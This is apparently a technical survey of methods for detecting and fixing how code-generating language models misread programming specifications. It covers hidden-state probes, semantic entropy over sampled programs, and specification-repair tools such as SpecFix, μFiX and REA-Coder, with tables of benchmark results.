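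They tested the method on six older models, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The largest gain was on HumanEval, where DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose 12.9 points, from 75.6% to 88.5%. In one task, CodeLlama-7B had missed a condition about uppercase vowels, and with anchoring it wrote a program that met the condition.

However, Tian and Zhang applied the method only to tasks whose first attempt had failed the benchmark's tests, so it could fix programs but could not break correct ones. When they applied it to every task, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained 7.6 points, 5.3 fewer than before. The difference probably comes from correct programs that anchoring broke. Across the six models, the average gain on HumanEval was 7.4 points when they used test results to select the tasks and 4.7 when they did not.

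Even the smaller gains don't establish that attention was the problem, because the method changes the final scores, not the attention weights. PASTA, an earlier method that edits attention directly, raised HumanEval results by only 1.2 points on three other models, compared with 7.3 for anchoring. Anchoring the words that programmers had marked as important gained 3.7 points on HumanEval, while anchoring the whole description gained 5.5. If models failed because they paid too little attention to key words, anchoring the marked words should have worked at least as well. Tian and Zhang suggest that a model needs different words at different steps, and that even spaces and separators help guide it.

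The results by prompt length fit their account better. With anchoring on for every task, the average gain was 1.1 points for the shortest third of HumanEval prompts and 11.7 for the longest third. The models failed more often on the long prompts, but the net gain was also larger as a share of those failures, at about 17% compared with 4%. Still, a longer prompt would normally hold a larger share of attention against the same amount of code, so the pattern may arise more because parts of the prompt compete with each other for attention than because the code competes with the prompt.

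### Predicting failure before the code exists

Attention weights show where information could have come from. Hidden states contain the information, but people can't read them directly, so researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a hidden state.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a problem before it had written any code. The procedure had four steps:

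1. Run the model on the prompts of 444 LiveCodeBench problems and record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. In this model, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers.
2. Let the model write a program for each problem, run the tests, and label the hidden state "pass" or "fail".
3. Set aside a fifth of the problems. On the rest, compress the hidden states to fewer dimensions and fit a set of weights that best separates passes from failures.
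4. Score the problems set aside and compare the scores with the labels.

For a compressed hidden state $h$, the probe computes

$$P(\text{pass} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Di Cicco repeated the last two steps with 50 random splits. The usual measure of success is AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen pass a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

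The probe reached an AUC of 0.881. Some of this came from prompt length, which alone gave an AUC of 0.657. To remove that influence, Di Cicco predicted each of the 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what remained. The AUC was still 0.842.

So the hidden state contains a good deal of information about success by the time the model finishes reading the prompt, but that information may not concern how the model read the task. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and a probe could score well by recognising topics that the model is bad at. A model can understand every clause of a hard problem and still fail to find an algorithm. Di Cicco also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which programs would exceed that limit.

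### Hard problems and wrong programs

Researchers can separate these possibilities by comparing several programs for the same problem. The problem's difficulty is then constant, so a probe has to detect something about the individual program.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs for each problem. They then showed each model its own programs, asked whether they were correct, and probed the hidden state at the end of that question. They compared the probes with other signals, including the model's stated answer and its confidence. To test how well the signals generalised, they trained on programs in one language and tested on another, using Python, C++ and Java.

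The AUC was between 0.67 and 0.81 for programs pooled from all the problems, depending on the method and model. It fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 when only programs for the same problem were compared. Most of the apparent ability to recognise wrong programs therefore came from recognising problems on which the model often fails. For Qwen3-Coder, no probe did better within a problem than the probability the model assigned to answering "Yes". Probes for gpt-oss-20b reached 0.69 to 0.78 within a problem when the language stayed the same, but they lost this advantage when it changed.

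The same doubt applies to longer tasks. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded hidden states from 22,714 runs in which agents edited real software projects. Their probes predicted whether the current version of the code would pass its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83. When they trained the same probes on randomly shuffled labels as a control, the AUC dropped to 0.50, which rules out the possibility that the probes produced the result by fitting noise.

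Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the code many steps later. For one of the two models, the AUC at 25 steps ahead was roughly 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other, then levelled off slightly above chance out to 50 steps. They interpret this as evidence that agents anticipate their future edits. But a probe that recognised difficult tasks would also predict failure any number of steps ahead, and the shuffled labels don't test for that.

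### How robust the signal is

Another approach controls for difficulty during training. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, gave models a correct and an incorrect program for each task and subtracted one program's hidden state from the other's. They then found the main direction in which these differences varied and scored new programs by how far their hidden states lay along it.

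In one example of a misread condition, the task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, but the incorrect program went through the odd positions. CodeLlama-7B gave the incorrect program the higher probability, but the direction ranked the correct one first. Choosing among sampled programs this way improved Pass@1 on HumanEval by a relative 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for a ranker trained for this purpose. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use software libraries, the improvement was 51.1%, though choosing a sample at random already gave 32.5%.

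In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this direction depends on how researchers extract it. They tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, training data, prompt wording, calculation method and position in the text. They used each direction to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

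No combination worked best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, one version scored 71% to 77% when it averaged the hidden states over the whole program, but 48% to 54% when it used the last token. On HumanEval, the last token worked better. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) had already found that the best layer and token position differ from model to model, and had trained a system to choose them automatically.

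The training data mattered even more on BigCodeBench. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices for the method that generally worked better, in which Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues calculated a direction as the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect programs.

| Source of the correct and incorrect programs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
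|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failed attempts from the same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| The same kind of pairs from MBPP+ | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Tasks and programs written by a language model | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Reference solutions from the same benchmark, with and without one inserted fault | 19.6 | 47.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to misreading. Ribeiro and colleagues made one small change to a correct program, such as replacing "and" with "or" or deleting a condition. A lost requirement can leave the same kind of fault. On new BigCodeBench pairs made in the same way, the direction was 83.3% accurate. When used to choose among the benchmark's own candidate programs, its accuracy fell below chance. Part of the loss came from using the wrong layer, but choosing the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised accuracy only to 32.9%.

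The direction evidently separated programs from damaged copies of them, which is different from recognising a wrong program that a model wrote independently. One general "correctness" direction is therefore unlikely to work as a detector of misreadings, which vary at least as much as the inserted faults did.

### Information that the model may not use

Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. The model may never use it, so a probe could detect a requirement that the generated code doesn't implement.

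Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, examined this gap on a different task, working out the single-digit result of a short program. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the correct result from the hidden state. They also copied the hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, when both methods succeeded, the probe could predict the result an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the model could produce it from the copied state. In other cases, the model never reached a state from which it could produce the answer, or it reached one and then lost the answer in later layers.

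The delay doesn't prove that the model ignored the information in the meantime, because the remaining layers may still have needed the program when it was removed. But the experiment shows why success with a probe is weak evidence about what the model will do.

A more direct test is to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this with six diffusion models in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. Their probes could separate passing from failing code, but pushing the hidden states in the direction associated with passing did not reliably improve the code. Pushing them in the opposite direction made it worse.

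Campos and colleagues identified a small part of the hidden state that controlled a model's verdict on a program but was of almost no use for telling whether the verdict was correct. Copying this part from one case to another usually transferred the verdict, and in some layers of gpt-oss-20b it produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. When the programming language changed, however, the same part predicted whether the verdict was correct with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than randomly chosen parts of the same size.

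### Probes for a single requirement

All these probes predict overall success or the model's answer. To detect a misreading, a probe would have to show how the model interpreted a single clause. Little work does this, and most of it concerns ordinary text.

An early example is *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), in which models had to write text containing a set of keywords. A probe estimated how many keywords the model had used so far, with a correlation of about 0.9. This suggests that models track their progress through a list of requirements, although a probe that measured only text length would also do fairly well, because the count rises as the text gets longer.

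*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports a weaker result for requirements considered one at a time. Its probes used the last token of a prompt about a dish to predict which of five ingredients the model would leave out. Guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time, and the best probes improved on this only modestly. Asking the model which ingredients it would use gave more accurate predictions than any probe.

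The closest work on code concerns security. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made tiny changes to programming prompts and checked whether the resulting code was still secure. In one case, they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a request for a function that unpacks an archive. DeepSeek-Coder-33B then left out a check that had stopped the archive from writing files outside the chosen folder.

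Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of security flaw, again using the last token of the prompt. The average AUC was 0.753 for flaws caused by failing to check or clean input, and 0.674 for flaws caused by a single poor choice, such as a weak algorithm. Each probe compared altered versions of closely related prompts in one programming language, so differences in problem difficulty explain much less of this result than they might explain of Di Cicco's. But the archive prompt never asked for the missing check, so the probes measure whether a model will meet unstated expectations more than whether it has understood a clause.

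*RealControlBench* (2026) describes a technique that could isolate a stated requirement. Researchers compare the hidden states for pairs of prompts that are identical except for one instruction, such as writing only in lowercase, to find a direction for that instruction. They can then add this direction to the hidden states for a new prompt without the instruction and see whether the model follows it anyway.

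Applying this to programming specifications would take some care, because a probe trained on k-largest prompts with and without the clause about order might learn only to detect the clause's words, which are in the prompt whether or not the model acts on them. Researchers would do better to label each hidden state by what the resulting program does, such as returning list order or sorted order. But programs sampled from the same prompt share the same hidden state at the prompt's last token, so researchers would also have to vary the wording or record hidden states while the model writes. They could then copy hidden states from a run that kept the list order into one that sorted the values, to test whether the model uses the information the probe found.

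## Detecting different readings by sampling many programs

If a specification can describe two tasks, a model may write some programs for one and some for the other. Researchers can detect this by comparing many programs sampled from the same prompt. The method needs only the model's output, not access to its internals, so it also works with commercial models.

### From programs to entropy

The procedure has four steps:

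1. Sample $N$ programs from the same specification, at a temperature above zero so that they can differ.
2. Run every program on the same inputs.
3. Group the programs that give identical outputs on all the inputs. Each group is a semantic cluster.
4. Measure how widely the programs spread over the clusters.

The usual measure is semantic entropy, which Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted to code from work on ordinary text. If cluster $c$ contains $n_c$ of the $N$ programs, its estimated probability is $p_c = n_c/N$, and the entropy is

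$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

The result is zero when all the programs behave alike. It reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when no two programs behave alike. For 20 programs, the maximum is about 3.0 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

In the k-largest task, detecting different readings depends heavily on the inputs. Reading A ignores the word "distinct", reading B sorts the values in descending order, and reading C returns whatever values exist when there are fewer than k.

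| Input list | k | Correct reading | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 5, 9, 1 | 2 | 5, 9 | 5, 9 | 9, 5 | 5, 9 |
| 9, 9, 5, 3 | 2 | 9, 5 | 9, 9 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 |
| 4, 4 | 2 | empty list | 4, 4 | empty list | 4 |

Suppose a model writes 20 programs, of which 14 are correct, 4 follow reading B and 2 follow reading A. The three inputs together separate them into three clusters:

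$$SE = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

With only the first input, the programs that follow reading A produce the same output as the correct ones. That leaves two clusters, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy drops to about 0.50 although the programs haven't changed.

More test inputs help separate programs that behave differently, but they can't guarantee that every difference is found. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) points out that checking exactly whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it for every pair. Test inputs only approximate this check. Sharma and David instead use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs at once.

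Comparing the text of the programs works poorly compared with running them. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tried clustering programs with a model trained to judge whether two passages mean the same thing. The model tended to put all the programs in one cluster, so the entropy hardly varied and was almost useless for telling correct code from incorrect.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether the most common reading is correct. It would still be 0.80 if the 14 programs had followed reading B and only 4 had been correct. Nor does it measure how much the clusters differ, so a program that crashes on every input counts the same as one that mishandles only an empty list. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) addresses this by adding a measure of the distance between clusters.

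### Treating any disagreement as ambiguity

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) treats a specification as ambiguous if the sampled programs form more than one cluster. The system prompts a language model for some initial inputs, then makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. If all the programs give the same outputs on these inputs, the system submits one of them. If the outputs differ, it gives the model one program from each cluster and prompts it to identify what in the text could have caused the difference. The model then writes questions for the user, and the system adds the answers to the specification.

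In one MBPP task, the description was "write a function to sort a list of elements". ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted in descending order and failed the tests. ClarifyGPT asked whether the order should be ascending or descending, and the answer led to a correct program.

With GPT-4, the rule flagged 140 of 427 MBPP problems. Ten people who had not worked on the system answered its questions, and Pass@1 over all 427 problems rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But these people could see the problems' unit tests, so their answers gave GPT-4 information missing from its original prompt. The score also rose from 51.5% to 60.2% on a version of the benchmark with about 100 tests per problem, so they weren't just passing on expected outputs. The gain shows that answers informed by tests are useful, but it doesn't show that the 140 descriptions were ambiguous.

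The rule probably flags many clear specifications. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) applied it with 20 programs per problem in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, the published version of their preprint on ambiguous requirements. It flagged 62% to 77% of LiveCodeBench problems, depending on the model. Yet Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, built their benchmark on LiveCodeBench because they considered its problem descriptions sufficiently complete. On the shorter and easier MBPP problems, the rule flagged 13% with DeepSeek-V3 and 30% with GPT-4o. Both models received the same descriptions, so the difference must come from the models or from chance.

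Ordinary bugs can make programs disagree even if the model understands the task perfectly. If each program has an independent 5% chance of an unusual bug that the inputs expose, 20 programs will all agree only 36% of the time. Invalid inputs can also cause disagreement. In the k-largest task, repeatedly subtracting 1 from k eventually makes it negative, which the specification doesn't cover. A Python program that ends with `[:k]` would then drop values from the end of its list, while another program might return an empty list.

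Sharma and David's system is less strict and declines to answer only when entropy exceeds a threshold. But a threshold doesn't separate ambiguity from bugs either. If 20 programs split evenly between two readings, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If 16 are correct and the other 4 each have a different bug, the entropy is higher, at 0.78. Cluster sizes are more informative here than entropy, since two large clusters suggest two readings, while several clusters of one program each suggest bugs.

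### Agreement on the wrong reading

The more serious weakness is that a model can misread a specification the same way every time. In the graph task described earlier, all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first occurrence of each repeated connection, although the prompt contained this example:

| Connections given | Output in the prompt's example | Output of all 20 programs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 2), (2, 3) |

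The connections (1, 2) and (2, 1) join the same two nodes, so the example required the program to delete both. The programs all behaved alike, so their entropy was zero. Following ClarifyGPT's rule would have meant treating the specification as clear and submitting a program that contradicted it.

Sampling can miss ambiguity in a text because it finds only the readings that the model adopts, not every plausible one. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the instruction to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list as an example of ambiguity. A model that always keeps one copy of each value will produce a single cluster of programs, however ambiguous the phrase is.

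Sampling more programs from the same model won't help much if it almost never adopts the other interpretation. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* pools programs from several models, which might help. But the models can all give a phrase like "remove duplicates" its usual meaning when the user meant something else, so their agreement doesn't prove they read the specification correctly. Detecting a shared misreading requires evidence, from outside the programs, of what the user wanted.

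### Rewriting the specification with SpecFix

SpecFix, the method that Jia and colleagues developed, gets this evidence from the examples in the specification. It measures example consistency, which is the share of the examples that a program gets right, averaged over the sampled programs:

$$EC = \sum_{c} p_c \times \frac{\text{examples that cluster } c \text{ passes}}{\text{all examples}}$$

In the graph task, entropy was 0 and example consistency was also 0, which shows that the programs agreed with each other and contradicted the user. SpecFix aims for an entropy of 0 and an example consistency of 1. (One sentence in the published paper gives these targets the wrong way round, but the algorithm has them right.)

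Instead of asking the user questions, SpecFix rewrites the specification until the model interprets it as the examples require:

1. The model extracts the examples from the specification, writes 20 programs and generates inputs for clustering them.
2. If at least one cluster passes every example, SpecFix selects the largest such cluster and rejects the others.
3. If no cluster passes every example, SpecFix takes a program from the largest cluster and has the model repair it until it does. The repaired program becomes the selected one, and the original becomes the rejected one.
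4. The model sees the specification, the selected and rejected programs, and their outputs. It identifies the wording that could have led to both behaviours and makes a small edit that allows only the selected one.
5. SpecFix samples 20 new programs from the edited text. It keeps the edit if example consistency has risen and entropy has fallen, and repeats the process up to three times.

Taken literally, the last step would reject a successful edit to the graph task, because entropy was already zero and couldn't fall. But Jia and colleagues report that the tool fixed this task, so it presumably also accepts edits that leave entropy unchanged. The tool added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and DeepSeek-V3 then consistently wrote correct programs.

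Choosing from the largest cluster can select a wrong program, as it would in a task that required encoding a message by swapping the case of all letters and replacing each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet, so that `test` becomes `TGST`. Of 20 programs, 18 replaced the vowels without swapping their case, which gives `TgST`. The other 2 were correct. The entropy was 0.33 nats (0.469 bits, as Jia and colleagues report it), and example consistency was 0.1.

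A majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour. With an automated version of ClarifyGPT, in which the model answered its own questions using the examples, Pass@1 fell from 10% to zero. Four of its five questions did not concern the behaviour on which the programs differed, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive. SpecFix selected the two programs that passed the examples and inserted the word "Additionally" before the instruction about vowels. Every program generated from the revised specification was correct.

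Jia and colleagues blame the missing conjunction between the two instructions, but this looks more like a misreading than an ambiguity, because the original text already said to swap the case of "all letters" and the examples confirmed it. SpecFix doesn't distinguish between the two. It can succeed with any wording that steers the model towards the examples, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the original text was ambiguous.

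In a clearer case of ambiguity from the same paper, a program had to compute the surface area of a square pyramid from its base edge and "height", and the only example gave 33 for the inputs 3 and 4. All 20 programs used the vertical height, which gives about 34.6. Using the slant height, measured up the middle of a sloping face, gives exactly 33. None of the programs passed the example, so SpecFix repaired one and then changed "height" to "slant height" in the text.

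The examples in Jia and colleagues' earlier preprint are also relevant to the "same characters" case, which the annotation studies left unresolved. In the preprint's version of this HumanEval task, `abcd` and `dddddddabc` are given as an example of strings that have the same characters. If the annotators' version included that example, the specification as a whole was clear and the model misread it.

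### How well the rewriting works

The published evaluation used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on LiveCodeBench and on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. On average, SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions. For those descriptions, Jia and colleagues report that Pass@1 improved by 30.9%. This is a relative figure, and their scores show an average rise from about 37% to 48%. They put the gain over all the problems at 4.09 percentage points, though the scores they list for the 12 combinations of model and benchmark give an average of 3.7. (The preprint tested three models and left out LiveCodeBench. It reported changes to 23.93% of descriptions, an improvement of 33.66% on those, and 4.3% overall.)

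Descriptions that SpecFix rewrote using one model also improved the other models' Pass@1, by 10.48% on average (9.6% in the preprint). This suggests that some of the edits made the text clearer for any reader. However, the improvement was only about a third as large as for the model that did the rewriting, and Pass@1 fell in 6 of the 36 combinations. Much of the benefit seems to come from fitting the text to the model that rewrote it.

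The preprint's counts show how much agreement can improve when correctness does not. They cover 389 rewritten descriptions from three models, averaged over three runs.

| Effect of the rewriting | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Entropy fell | 80% |
| Pass@1 rose | 32% |
| Pass@1 fell | 11% |

Pass@1 didn't change for most of the descriptions, in some cases perhaps because the model already solved the problem or couldn't solve it under any wording. The published paper reports a much lower rate of harmful edits, 3.23%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Jia and colleagues found that most of these errors occurred when the correct and incorrect clusters were about the same size and SpecFix selected the wrong one.

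This can happen whenever the examples don't separate the readings. Suppose the k-largest specification had only the first row of the table as an example. Programs that follow the correct reading and programs that follow reading A would both pass it. If most programs followed reading A, SpecFix would select them and edit the specification so that it unambiguously describes the wrong task. Jia and colleagues tested a safeguard that asks the user to choose between two programs when no cluster is clearly the largest. The user had to choose for 10.8% of the edits, and the safeguard cut the rate of harmful edits to 1.58%, but the "user" was a simulation that chose by running the hidden tests.

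Example consistency, which uses outside evidence of what the user wants, contributes more to the method's success than entropy, which measures how much the programs disagree. Removing example consistency lowered Pass@1 by an average of 2.2 points, while removing entropy lowered it by an average of 0.9. These figures follow the paper's table of scores, but its text swaps them.

Xu and colleagues later ran SpecFix on newer models and mostly harder problems. The table gives the average Pass@1, in per cent, over six sets of tests and the average number of tokens SpecFix used per problem. Self-Repair is a simpler method that revises a program based on how it fails.

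| Model | Plain prompt | Self-Repair | SpecFix | Tokens used by SpecFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.2 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 129,100 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.3 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 292,700 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.7 | 55.9 | 61.8 | 225,500 |

SpecFix improved on a plain prompt by 10 to 13 points, but Self-Repair achieved much of that gain without sampling a large set of programs. SpecFix also used more tokens than any of the nine other methods compared. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 66 times as many as a plain prompt.

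Newer models can also limit how researchers sample. GPT-5-mini doesn't accept a custom temperature, so Xu and colleagues ran it at its default temperature and the other two models at 0.8. Since temperature affects how much programs vary, entropy measured on one model isn't directly comparable with entropy measured on another. Entropy also depends on the number of samples. In a trial by Jia and colleagues, average entropy rose from 0.096 with 5 programs to 0.112 with 20, then changed little.

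### Whether models notice ambiguity themselves

Sampling would be unnecessary if models could recognise an unclear specification and ask about it. Fang and colleagues tested whether they can by deleting one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. For each deleted detail, they wrote down the question that would recover it. They told the models to ask one question at a time if anything was ambiguous, and otherwise to write the program. GPT-4o compared each question a model asked with the prepared ones, and the model received the answer if there was a match.

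A model needed to ask about 1.65 questions per problem on average to recover all the missing information. The table shows how many questions each model asked, its Pass@1 (%) after any answers, and its Pass@1 (%) on the complete descriptions.

| Model | Questions per problem | Pass@1 after questions | Pass@1 with complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
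| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 41.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3 | 50.0 |

Asking more questions didn't mean asking about the missing details. When one detail was missing, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked for it most often, in 30% of cases. When two were missing, no model asked for both in more than 8% of cases. Extended reasoning slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's code on complete descriptions but didn't make it better at asking questions. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

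The benchmark probably overstates the problem, because some of the deleted details weren't needed. In one task, a stack starts with 100 cards labelled 0, and the program must process up to 100 instructions to add or remove a card. When the researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card, the model's program crashed. It had started with an empty stack, although the remaining text still said there were 100 cards. Another task asked for a "shortest palindrome" beginning with a given string. When the researchers deleted an example in which `ABC` becomes `ABCBA`, the model's program produced `ABCCBA`, which is a palindrome but not the shortest.

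In both cases, the text still stated the requirements that the programs broke, so the models didn't need to ask a question, although Fang and colleagues present both as failures to notice ambiguity. The deleted sentence and example seem to have kept the models from misreading the rest, much as redundancy appeared to do when Akli and colleagues removed constraints from LiveCodeBench problems.

Models have the opposite problem when asked directly whether a text is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues found that models caught most of the ambiguous requirements but also flagged too many clear ones, and usually failed to identify which words caused the ambiguity. Jia and colleagues had each model judge whether a description was ambiguous and, if so, rewrite it according to the most likely interpretation. GPT-4o rewrote 83% of the MBPP descriptions, while Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote only 2% of those in LiveCodeBench.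 Pass@1 fell in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations.

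## Questioning the model and hiding parts of the specification

Sampling can't expose a misreading that every program shares, because none of them contradicts it. Two other methods examine a model roughly as a teacher might check whether a student has understood a problem, by asking for an explanation and comparing it with an answer known to be right. How much these methods reveal depends largely on where the right answers come from.

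### Hiding the output of a worked example

μFiX, the method from *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation*, takes its answers from the examples in the specification. It first appeared in a 2023 preprint and reached a software engineering conference in 2025.

Problem 84 in HumanEval is an example. The program receives a positive whole number and must return "the total sum of its digits in binary". In one example, the input is 1000 and the output is 1. The program should add the decimal digits, 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, and write the total in binary. A model could easily reverse the steps, writing 1000 in binary as 1111101000 and then adding those digits to get 6.

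Simply asking for an explanation would not reliably expose the error. GPT-3.5 explained the example wrongly, but its explanation still ended with the correct output, which it could copy from the specification. μFiX therefore hides the output:

1. The model explains how the program should get from each example's input to its output.
2. μFiX removes the output from the explanation, and the model works it out again by following the explanation's logic.
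3. If the result differs from the output in the specification, μFiX tells the model that its understanding is incorrect and asks for a new analysis. By default, it does this once.
4. The model writes a program from the specification and the explanation, and μFiX runs the program on the examples.

The check can expose a misreading only if it changes the output of an example. Suppose the k-largest specification has one example, with the list 5, 3, 5, 9, 1, k = 2 and the output 5, 9. A model that sorts the values (reading B) would derive 9, 5 and fail the check, but one that ignores "distinct" (reading A) or mishandles lists with too few values (reading C) would pass. A model can also fail the check by making an arithmetic mistake, even if its explanation is right.

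### Comparing the explanation with the code

The second part of μFiX begins if the program fails an example. The model writes a summary of its own code, which serves as an estimate of the understanding it used while programming. μFiX then gives the model the explanation, the summary, the code and the test results, and asks it to revise the explanation. (Specine, a later method from Tian and Chen, has the model fill in a fixed template instead of writing a free summary.)

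In problem 84, the summary mentioned digits, binary and a sum but didn't relate them correctly. The revised explanation spelled out 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, and GPT-3.5 then wrote a correct program.

The explanation and the summary can differ because explaining a task and programming it draw on different abilities. According to the μFiX paper, a model may overlook part of a correct explanation because it is not used to writing code from that kind of wording. That would be an adherence failure. The explanation and summary can also differ because the code has an ordinary bug or because the model summarised the code badly.

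Even when μFiX detects an error, the model may not find the cause. Jia and colleagues ran μFiX with DeepSeek-V3 on the pyramid task, where the example's output of 33 is correct only if "height" means slant height. The model correctly added the area of the base to the area of the sides, but its result differed slightly from 33. It attributed the difference to rounding and did not revise its interpretation of "height", and none of its programs passed the tests.

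A model can even match this example's output by wrongly assuming rounding. If it treats the height as vertical, the sloping faces measure about 4.27 up the middle, and rounding that down to 4 before calculating the area gives exactly 33.

### How much μFiX helps

The original evaluation used GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on HumanEval, MBPP, 300 problems sampled from APPS (a collection of 10,000 programming problems), and versions with extra tests. The table gives GPT-3.5's Pass@1 percentages on two of these benchmarks.

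| Method | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.8 | 16.3 |
| Structured reasoning, then Self-Repair | 81.7 | 25.0 |
| μFiX without the hidden-output check | 81.1 | 24.3 |
| μFiX without the comparison with code | 85.4 | 27.7 |
| μFiX with Self-Repair instead of the comparison | 86.0 | 30.7 |
| Full μFiX | 90.2 | 35.7 |

The hidden-output check and the correction it triggers contributed more to μFiX's performance than the comparison with code did. Without them, μFiX did no better than structured reasoning followed by Self-Repair.

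Extra computation doesn't seem to explain this. On average over the six sets of tests, the first part of μFiX scored 11.45% higher, in relative terms, than structured reasoning alone. Using the same number of model calls to write and rank more programs improved the score by only 3.65%. μFiX also scored higher when it used more examples per problem. On HumanEval, it scored 82.3% with one example, 85.4% with two and 90.2% with all of them.

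Most of μFiX's advantage has disappeared on newer models. When Jia and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval and MBPP, it changed Pass@1 by between −0.5 and +1.1 points. They suggest that these benchmarks are now too easy to leave much room for improvement.

But the small average also hides gains and losses. On the 73 MBPP descriptions that SpecFix had rewritten for DeepSeek-V3, μFiX raised Pass@1 from 37.7% to 43.5%. Over all 378 descriptions, Pass@1 fell slightly, from 79.4% to 79.1%, so μFiX must have lowered the score on the descriptions that SpecFix had not rewritten. One possible reason is that its explanations made the MBPP prompts about four and a half times as long. Jia and colleagues warn that too much explanation can weaken a model's grasp of the original text.

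On harder problems, which leave more room for improvement, μFiX does little better than Self-Repair, a method that never examines the model's understanding. Xu and colleagues ran both methods on three newer models, and μFiX's average Pass@1 was 0.3 to 1.0 points higher. In tests by Li and colleagues on four models, μFiX ranged from 1.4 points below Self-Repair to 2.3 points above it.

### Asking questions with REA-Coder

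Examples cover only a few inputs, so REA-Coder, the method that Li and colleagues published in April 2026, asks about the specification directly. It works in two stages. The first takes place before the model writes any code:

1. The model writes a checklist of up to 20 questions about the specification, along with reference answers. The questions cover matters such as the purpose of the program and the meaning of the examples. A few question-and-answer pairs written by people show the model what is expected.
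2. The model answers the questions from the specification.
3. The model compares its answers with the reference answers. REA-Coder removes the questions it got right and records what went wrong with the others.
4. The model adds clarifications to the specification to correct these errors, leaving the original text in place.
5. The model writes a program from the supplemented specification, and REA-Coder runs it on the public tests. If it passes, REA-Coder submits it.

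If the program fails, the second stage checks whether the code reflects the specification. REA-Coder hides important phrases in the specification, and the model tries to recover them from the code. Each hidden phrase must be a complete unit of meaning, with enough visible text around it to make sense of the gap. Labels such as "input" and "output" stay visible, but the details that follow them can be hidden.

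The k-largest task shows what this could reveal.

| Hidden phrase | Misreading in the code | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| "the k largest distinct values" | A | "the k largest values" |
| "in the order in which they first appear" | B | "in descending order" |
| "return an empty list" | C | "return all of them" |

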